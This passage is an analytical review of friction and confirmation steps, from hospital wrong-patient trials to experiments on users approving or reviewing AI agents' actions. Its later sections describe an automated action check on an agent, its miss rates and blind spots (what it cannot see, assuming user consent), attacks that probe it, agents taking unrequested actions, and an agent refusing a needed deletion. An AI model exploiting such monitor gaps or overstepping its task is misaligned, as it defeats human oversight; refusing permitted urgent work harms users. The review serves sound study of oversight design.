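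*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of two kinds of confirmation, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen. A third group ordered as usual. The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16%, and entering the details reduced them by 40%.

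Five emergency departments in New York showed clinicians a confirmation box with the patient's full name, birth date and record number, which they could not close for 2.5 seconds. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000.

These steps prevent errors but take staff time. If a step adds *t* seconds to each session, a share *b* of sessions are for the wrong patient, and the step prevents a share *r* of those errors, staff spend *t*/(*br*) seconds for each error prevented. The last column of the table assumes one session in 1,000 is for the wrong patient. The times come from Classen and Adelman.

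| Step | Added time | Reduction in errors | Staff time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm | 0.5 seconds | 16% | 52 minutes |
| Forced delay | 2.5 seconds | 30% | 2.3 hours |
| Re-enter details | 6.6 seconds | 40% | 4.6 hours |

The click takes the least staff time per error prevented, but it fails to prevent most errors. A hospital that moves from the click to re-entry spends about seven hours of staff time on each further error it prevents, which may still be worthwhile if some of those errors would have killed someone. In the emergency departments, where mistakes were more common, the delay took 1.5 hours for each error prevented and about two minutes per shift.

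The three steps differ in what they require people to do as well as in how long people spend on them, so the table doesn't establish that errors fall because of the extra time. The delay's effect is also hard to rank precisely against the others, because it comes from comparing the same departments before and after the change, not from the randomised trial.

The causes of the errors suggest another reason why re-entry worked best. An interruption or distraction caused the error in 137 of the 170 confirmed cases. For example, a doctor might take a phone call, open another patient's record to answer a question, and then order a drug without switching back. The doctor knows who the drug is for, but a confirmation click catches the error only if they notice the wrong name on the screen. If they have to type the details of the patient they have in mind, the computer will reject them because they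 don't match the open record. This advantage disappears if the doctor copies the details from the screen.

Re-entry kept helping clinicians even though they had to do it in every ordering session and more than 99.9% of orders are for the right patient. Friction tied to the relevant fact can therefore keep working when people meet it constantly, although it would take less of their time if it were rare.

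However, the trial counted only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected, which The Hospitalist's summary of the emergency-department study calls "intercepted" orders. On average, clinicians cancelled these orders 78 seconds after placing them. The methadone order would not have counted, because nobody cancelled it in time. Re-entry probably prevents some unnoticed mistakes too, since noticed and unnoticed mistakes start the same way. But the count would also fall if confirming a patient's identity made clinicians less likely to check their orders afterward.

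### A block that delayed treatment

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly absolute block on ordering the two together. Clinicians usually had to call the pharmacy to override it. In the comparison group, orders went through as before, and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the interaction.

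The block worked well, judged by what clinicians did next. Penn Medicine reports that 342 of about 8,800 prescriptions for either drug set off an alert. The researchers had defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57% of alerts in the blocked group and 14% in the comparison group.

After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial. Four patients in the blocked group had needed one of the drugs immediately but got it late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. None were harmed, according to Penn Medicine, but the researchers considered the delays clinically important.

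The measure of success could not have revealed this problem, because it counted giving up on a drug that the patient needed as a desired response. Clinicians responded as desired to 111 of the block's 194 alerts, compared with about 26 had they done so at the comparison group's rate. The block therefore changed what clinicians did in about 85 cases, and the trial found one clinically important delay for roughly every 21 of those cases. Some of the other changes must have spared patients a dangerous drug combination, but the ten-minute count does not show how many.

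Strom's block was rarer and more specific than Adelman's re-entry step, but those qualities were not enough to make it safe. The two steps differed most in their effect when the clinician was right. Re-entry took about seven seconds, after which the order went ahead, whereas the block could keep a patient from getting treatment. The block also applied to a different sort of decision. A doctor knows whether a record belongs to the intended patient, but whether that patient should take both drugs depends on how badly they need each one and what else the doctor could prescribe. Requiring clinicians to give a reason for prescribing both drugs, then letting the order through, might have caught careless orders without holding up urgent ones, though clinicians might also have learned to type any reason that worked.

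An agent's refusal to act can also delay something urgent. A user can usually wait if an agent will not delete old files. But if a full disk has stopped a hospital's booking system and deleting old logs would restart it, each hour of refusal keeps the system down. Measuring success by the number of blocked deletions would still count that refusal as a success.

### Restrictions people work around

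Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports that clinicians limited to one open patient record had similar error rates to clinicians allowed up to four. Adelman's group ran this trial with 3,356 clinicians, half in each group, after American safety guidance recommended the one-record limit in 2016. The limit had seemed sensible because most wrong-patient orders followed an interruption.

Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* why the revised guidance drops the limit. They reviewed 148 publications from 2017 onwards and found that the limit had not reduced errors. Clinicians told researchers that they got round it by borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders by word of mouth, both of which make mistakes harder to trace. Adelman co-wrote the review and several of the trials it relies on,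 but the evidence went against a restriction that the group's earlier findings had seemed to support.

Staff can also complete a check without achieving its purpose. Many hospitals print a barcode on each patient's wristband, and a nurse scans it before giving a drug. This works well at the bedside, but some staff scan a copy of the wristband somewhere else, so the scan goes through without showing that the right patient is there. The new guidance suggests scanning the patient's fingerprints, palm veins or face just before a drug is given, which staff can do only if the patient is present. It also warns that facial recognition may be less accurate for Black patients.

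The guidance now puts more weight on showing the patient's photograph at the top of the record, which adds no friction. A doctor who has opened the wrong record may notice the unfamiliar face. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (2020) examined 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph was displayed. The photographs took none of the clinicians' time and did not have to be dismissed.

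The photographs in that study weren't assigned at random, and patients who have one on file may differ from those who don't, such as people who arrive unconscious in an ambulance. Weatherford and colleagues also cite a second large study with a similar result, and a simulation in which people noticed sooner that they were in the wrong record when it had a photograph. A photograph would still be of little help with a patient the doctor has never met.

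## Experiments on slowing people down before they accept AI advice

Unlike the doctors who re-entered a patient's details to confirm something they already knew, people who take advice from an AI often do not know the right answer, so they have to judge whether the advice is correct. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced cognitive forcing to this setting. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression.

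### Deciding first, waiting, or asking

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to cut the carbohydrates. For each meal, they picked an ingredient to remove and a replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI recommended a swap and explained it with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, the AI wrongly recommended removing something other than the main source of carbohydrates.

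The experiment compared three forcing designs with designs that showed the recommendation and its explanation at once. In one forcing design, people chose an answer before they saw the recommendation, and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, people removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time with explanations alone and 48% of the time with forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with explanations alone and 27% of the time with forcing. People who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

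The three forcing designs worked about equally well, even though one required only a one-second click and another a thirty-second wait. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between them, but it provides no evidence that longer delays make people think more.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They rated them only slightly lower on trust and liking, and chance could explain those differences. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the advice was wrong. This is a problem for companies that choose designs by asking users what they like.

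Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mostly helped those who scored high. When the AI's advice was wrong, high scorers got the whole swap right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which may be chance. But on the easier task of spotting the ingredient to remove, the two groups gained almost equally, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The high scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

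### Why fewer acceptances can be a bad result

Forcing did not improve people's overall scores. They found the right ingredient for 56% of all meals with explanations and 57% with forcing. If they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, name the possible outcomes this way:

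| | The person accepts the advice | The person refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance, if the person corrects the error |

Acceptance is lower in the right column than in the left in every row, but this is an improvement only in the bottom row. Even there, with forcing, people rejected the AI's wrong ingredient about half the time, and in half of those cases they chose another wrong one. This second error matters less for an agent's actions, because refusing a harmful deletion prevents it whatever the user does next.

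Judging roughly from the averages that Buçinca and colleagues published, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing when the AI was right. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the advice was right. If *q* is the share of advice that is wrong, forcing changes overall accuracy by 0.19*q* − 0.05(1 − *q*). It improves accuracy only when more than about 21% of the advice is wrong, and in the experiment 25% was. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the same forcing would make people less accurate overall. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a piece of wrong advice did at least 26 times as much harm as failing to follow a piece of right advice. That is plausible when the advice is to delete a company's only customer records, but not when it is to do a test run.

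Many experiments measure only how much people use the advice, so they cannot support a calculation like this. A common measure is the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people switch from their first answer to the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes such measures from appropriate reliance, which requires using helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice.

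Whether an intervention appears to work can depend on whether researchers measure overreliance or appropriate reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. One group saw a standing disclaimer, another saw the AI's uncertain words highlighted, and a third got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but none generally made reliance more appropriate. Some people became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

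In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice. Nobody made them take longer, so harder problems may have caused both the delay and the rejections. Still, one would expect this pattern if extra time makes people more sceptical without making them better informed.

### Later tests of forcing

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has a weakness when the person and the AI make the same mistake, because agreement reassures people whether or not the answer is right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people took only about half as long over their second decision when the AI agreed with their first. The method also requires people to do the job themselves first, which is reasonable for a picture of a meal but would defeat the purpose of an agent that edits thirty files.

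Delaying advice can mean that people never see it. In an emergency-medicine study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants had answered and moved on before the delayed advice appeared in 103 of the 306 cases where it was correct (34%) and 31 of the 102 cases where it was wrong (30%). The delay therefore kept participants from seeing good and bad advice at about the same rate.

Making people ask for advice may offer little protection. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people in which AI advice appeared automatically, and compares it with an earlier experiment in which people had to request the advice. The results were largely the same. In both, people with access to the AI were much less willing to say they did not know.

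Of these methods, forcing questions are the closest to what Mitchell and colleagues propose for agents, since one of the prompts they suggest is a question about what assumption an approval rests on. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested a similar question in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing jobs, such as tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

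One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Every group then wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

The people who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors. Those who imagined a failure missed the most, although users found the question about failure more helpful. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question looked harmful, with odds of accurate feedback 55% lower than for the plain button. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend that question as the most effective.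 Since the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either question to the button.

A warning without a question did better in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Some participants also had a separate assistant, an animated dog, that watched the conversation for manipulation.

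| Help given | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A warning at the moment of manipulation | 53.7% |
| The same warning, plus a written response | 63.0% |

The written response may have distracted people from the warning, or the two groups may have differed by chance, as the gap between them was not significant. Only the plain warning clearly beat no help. Yet 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so people can resist bad advice without being able to point to it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted only manipulative recommendations, so the warnings may also have put people off good ones. They also cite a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

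### Six frictions in a chatbot

All these experiments gave people a recommendation to accept or reject. In ordinary chatbot use, people also decide what to ask for and how much of the reply to use. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, added friction to each exchange and observed how 24 people adapted to it. Each person wrote eight short paragraphs on general topics such as nuclear power. They wrote six with a chatbot that had a different friction each time, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without a chatbot. After each paragraph, they rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own, from 1 to 5. The average rating with the ordinary chatbot was 2.0.

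| Friction | Rise in ownership rating | How some people responded |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 | Worked out their own argument, or got frustrated if they already had one |
| The prompt needs 20 words, and the reply is about half its length at most | 1.92 | Padded the prompt with repeated letters or earlier replies |
| Each reply is one sentence | 1.38 | Asked separately for a thesis, claims and evidence |
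| The reply disappears after 15 seconds | 1.21 | Asked for single sentences, or wrote the paragraph themselves |
| The user drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 | Gave their own view, then had the chatbot write it up |
| The user holds down four keys to read the reply | 1.00 | Asked for shorter replies |

Every friction made people take longer and report a higher workload. Writing the paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and about twice that when prompts needed 20 words. With every friction, people were slower on average than when they wrote alone. Outside a study, many would presumably have switched the friction off or stopped using the chatbot.

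At the end of the session, the researchers gave people some arithmetic to clear their short-term memory, then asked them to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.88 for the paragraph they had written alone and 0.38 for the one they had written with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot that only asked questions raised recall by 0.40, nearly to the level of unaided writing. Drafting an answer first was the only friction that did not significantly improve recall, perhaps because people could still adopt the finished text the chatbot gave them afterwards.

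The frictions that restricted access to the AI's advice mostly made people think about the restriction. One participant described being preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info". Holding down four keys takes continuous effort, but a person can do it without considering whether the reply is true.

Chen and Gero planted no errors in the replies, so their results do not show whether any friction made people better at noticing wrong advice. A person can remember a paragraph well and feel that it is their own while believing a mistake in it. The sessions lasted only about an hour, which was too short to show whether people would get used to the questions.

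### Friction as a defence of independent thought

Remembering and owning one's work may matter even when it does not make the work more accurate. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI that takes no effort to use leads people to give up reasoning for themselves. In its account, people mistake a fluent answer for a correct one, and a tidy explanation satisfies their wish for certainty, so they stop looking. Novices suffer most because they never build the knowledge they would need to judge later answers. The paper proposes showing users several AI models that disagree, including one that plays devil's advocate, and letting users decide between them.

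Xu and colleagues count a one-click acceptance as a failure "regardless of the output's objective accuracy". This is a value judgment, so an experiment on accuracy cannot refute it. For someone who shares it, Chen and Gero's results on memory are more relevant than Buçinca's on wrong advice. The judgment is harder to apply when a user approves a routine test run, where they have little to gain from thinking independently. Xu and colleagues would also rule out friction for low-stakes searches and emergencies.

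Xu and colleagues' evidence is much narrower than their theory. They used a language model to classify 1,223 papers on how people interact with AI. Among those from early 2026, 67.3% were about making AI easier to use, 19.6% about making agents more autonomous, and 13.1% about protecting human judgement, down from 19.1% in 2025. These figures measure what researchers write about, not whether users have become less independent or whether models that argue with users would help. Xu and colleagues present the effects on users as hypotheses to test, including the possibility that too much friction overwhelms people and makes them defer to the AI even more.

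They also suggest a way to test what friction does, using the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one threshold for accepting or another for refusing. Let the thresholds be at *a* and 0. The person starts at *z*, which is close to *a* if they trust the AI before looking. The evidence then moves them at an average rate *v*, which is positive for right advice and negative for wrong advice. With one unit of noise, the chance of accepting is

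(1 − e<sup>−2*vz*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−2*va*</sup>).

Suppose *a* is 2. A trusting user who gets weak evidence can improve in two ways:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user, weak evidence (*z* = 1.6, *v* = ±0.5) | 92% | 62% |
| Neutral user, weak evidence (*z* = 1, *v* = ±0.5) | 73% | 27% |
| Trusting user, stronger evidence (*z* = 1.6, *v* = ±1) | 98% | 44% |

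Xu and colleagues expect friction to make users neutral and more reliant on the evidence. If it only makes them neutral, they will reject a lot of good advice, as Buçinca's participants seem to have done to a smaller extent. Stronger evidence helps users accept good advice and reject bad advice, but a delay or an extra click does not supply any evidence.

### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking AI advice is worth the effort. On this view, people often accept wrong advice because checking it would take about as much work as doing the task themselves. If so, designers can get people to check more by making checking easier.

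In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, that route went through a wall.

The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. The small mazes were easy to solve without help, so the highlighted route saved little effort. The researchers also tested the same route written out in words ("left, up, right"), which took more work to follow. People who saw this version relied on wrong suggestions about as often as those who saw no explanation.

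In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, and the display nearly gave the answer away, but an easy check is supposed to make errors obvious.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. That fits the theory, but *Raising the Stakes* found a nonsignificant tendency in the opposite direction, with people deferring more to wrong advice when more was at stake. A user who is worried about being wrong may check more carefully, or may prefer to rely on the AI.

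An explanation can make AI advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on the AI mostly when it was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Vasconcelos and colleagues see cognitive forcing as another way of changing how much effort each choice takes, since a forced step makes accepting advice more work. But it adds that work whether the advice is right or wrong, while making advice easier to check reduces effort in both cases. In the earlier example with one harmful request in a thousand, spending a minute reading each prompt saved only about half a minute of repairs on average. If the relevant facts were visible at a glance and the check took ten seconds, reading every prompt would be worthwhile.

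This suggests that an agent's approval prompt should make the facts easy to find while still leaving the user a real choice. The agent could show what `data_old` contains and offer "delete", "move" and "keep" with none of them highlighted. The maze studies support showing the facts this way, but they did not test presenting the options without a recommendation. They also depended on a route that always exposed the AI's mistake, whereas an agent's own summary of a directory can leave out the customer records. The display would therefore have to take its facts directly from the file system.

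## Experiments in which people approve or review an agent's work

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request among an agent's routine ones. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

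Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran its automated action check on the same commands, and the check blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

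If either a refusal or a block were enough to stop a command, the testers and the check together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the testers alone would have stopped, but only 0.6 points more than the check alone.

One reason to keep a person alongside an automated check is that the two might make different mistakes. The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. They refused 6, and chance would rarely produce a shortfall that large, so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too. But the testers were working on code that wasn't their own, so they had no private knowledge of it. A developer who knows what a colleague keeps in `data_old` might catch a deletion that looks harmless to everyone else.

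Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue seems to explain the testers' decline, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure. Even if a designer could keep people as alert as they were at the start, they would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Testers could have become less willing to refuse any command, as people do when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), but Anthropic does not report how often they refused acceptable ones. It also does not say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when it appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend over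 a longer period. Reviewers of agent-written code had an approval rate 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first, though some may have learned that the agents' code was good enough to approve.

Anthropic sells the agent and used these results to justify making the check the default. The testers also had little to lose, and a developer looking after a live database might read more carefully. The experiment compared the check only with ordinary prompts, so it gives no direct evidence about whether risk-targeted prompts, or prompts that require the user to answer a question, would work.

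### How often the automated check is wrong

Anthropic had already published error rates for an earlier version of the check, which works in two stages. The first stage is quick and biased towards blocking. The second, slower stage checks flagged actions again and allows those that seem acceptable.

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using | Acceptable action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
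| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside | Action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it represents only about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

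In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. It also does not see what earlier commands returned, so if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the check has no evidence of whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

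Suppose an agent used the check to decide when to prompt its user, and one action in 1,000 was harmful. At these rates, the first stage would flag about 86 of the 1,000 actions, and only about 1% of those would be harmful. After both stages, about five would remain, and roughly one in six would be harmful. A user who saw only those five would have far more reason to read each prompt than one who saw all 1,000. But the check would miss 17% of the harmful actions, and the user would never get a prompt about them. In Claude Code itself, though, the agent usually looks for a safer route before it asks the user anything.

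Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later helped Anthropic strengthen the check by attacking it with artificial examples. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% does not apply to ordinary work. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's agents with instructions planted in web pages or files while the check was on, and every attempt failed.

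The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026, accepted that the check was better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation. He also did not see how any version of the check could stop a harmful program that arrived as an ordinary-looking step in a project's own instructions. Anthropic considers the check a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully.

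### Prompting for fewer actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of risk-targeted prompts. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other 7, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

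Some participants had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. Others saw prompts for only the 10 actions that a model had picked out, including all 7 unrequested ones, so unrequested actions made up 70% of their prompts instead of 39%. This second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 for the first. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, while people who saw every prompt blocked 59.6%. That difference may be due to chance, since the margins of error on Yan's other comparisons were 11 or 12 points, but there is no sign that fewer, better-chosen prompts made people stricter. The shorter set of prompts saved about 22 seconds per person, and slightly more of the necessary actions went ahead (96.9% against 94.1%).

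Targeting prompts by risk is supposed to prevent fatigue, but eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes are probably too few to cause much of it. It is also unclear how many approvals were mistakes. For example, 86% of people across these two groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travellers might welcome it.

A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant still prompted them about 11 times. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. Their rules and refusals together blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions.

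Before the simulation, all participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle some of these actions. The rule-setters later saw prompts for 56 unrequested actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. Yan's experiment does not show why. Setting a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or they may have changed their minds when they saw a particular request. Yan added more rule-setters after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those who had been randomly assigned.

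An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested action and no necessary ones. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, but the participants could not have known its effect when they set the rule.

### Showing what an action would lead to

A prompt may also fail because it does not show what makes the action harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file's name looks ordinary. To see the problem, the user has to know how the agent made the file.

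Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
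| The same facts, with the consequence assembled into one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the assembled statement shows the user that the attachment came from the full invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It does not show that this breaks the user's instructions, so the user still has to judge that.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Hossain and colleagues also compared the log with the assembled statement to find out whether assembling those facts helped. After adjustment, people who saw the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people who saw the log, but the data were compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement may not have changed what people approved, but it saved them about five seconds per decision.

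People took twice as long with the assembled statement as with the short description. They spent the extra time reading relevant facts, rather than just waiting as they would for a countdown. But half of the requests were harmful, which gave people good reason to be suspicious. If they behaved the same way when only one request in 100 was harmful, they would spend about an hour and a half longer reading and refuse about 19 more acceptable requests for each additional harmful request they stopped. That might be worthwhile for requests that could expose customers' records, but not for edits that version control can undo. But people would probably be less suspicious if harmful requests were rare, so they would stop fewer of them.

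The facts on the screen came from a separate program that recorded the agent's actions, not from the agent's own description. In tests with two small AI models, Hossain and colleagues also let this program block actions by itself. This cut the number of runs in which the agents carried out harmful actions from 110 to 13, out of 240 that contained an attack. The number of ordinary tasks they completed fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. A program that records actions well enough to inform a person can therefore also block many harmful actions without that person's involvement.

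The recorder did worse when some of its records were missing. If it blocked everything it could not assess, the agent completed only 76.7% of ordinary tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. They did not test how people would respond to such a note. Every statement in the experiment was correct, so they also did not test how people would respond to a wrong one.

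*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows the risk of wrong statements more clearly. It reports three studies of an agent that searches the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the last study, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They saw the agent's ordinary log for every question. For some questions, they also saw a list of the answer's requirements, each marked to show whether the agent had met it, and a list of the assumptions the agent had made.

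People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the lists, compared with 271 with the log alone. But people with the lists judged 77% of all answers correctly, against 73% with the log alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The marks on the lists followed the agent's log, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Hossain and colleagues' separate recorder would avoid that particular mistake.

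People also accepted wrong answers because the agent's method seemed sensible. In an earlier study in the series, they recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw its requirements and assumptions, though the questions differed between the two displays. A sensible plan can still fail because of one step. For example, in six attempts at a task comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three found the correct answer.

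### Watching an agent use the web

Some products let people watch an agent as it works in a browser and step in when something looks wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 16 websites built for the study, each with one manipulative design. For example, one site had a pre-ticked box that shared the user's data, and another made registration look compulsory. Each of the 22 participants used eight of the sites themselves. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, and could pause it, let it continue or skip the task.

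Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they oversaw the agent. They did better with the agent on ten designs and worse on two. But they were slightly less likely to notice that a site was manipulative. They reported noticing nothing in 66% of tasks with the agent and 59% of tasks alone.

Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator earlier without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the manipulative designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five.

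| | People working alone | People overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 designs that Operator avoided by itself | 90% avoided | 98% avoided |
| The 5 designs where Operator stopped to ask | 33% avoided | 54% avoided |

Overseers still fell for the manipulation almost half the time on the five designs where the agent needed a person's judgement. They did better than people working alone, but only about eleven people faced each design in each condition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

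Overseers often avoided a trap without noticing it. Many stopped the task when the agent did something they did not expect, such as accepting a site's terms without scrolling through them. Since every site contained a trap, stopping was always a safe choice. The same habit would interrupt a lot of acceptable work on ordinary websites, but the experiment did not include any, so it could not measure how much.

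Several people looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight complained of having to switch between the panel showing the agent's plan and the one showing the page. Much of people's attention went to working out what the agent was doing. Watching a recording may have made this worse, since they could not take over and look around the site themselves.

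### Whether a failure makes people more alert

Monderman expected people to take more care once they felt that something could go wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea by having a coding agent fail in front of its users. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect, meaning that it passed those tests but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

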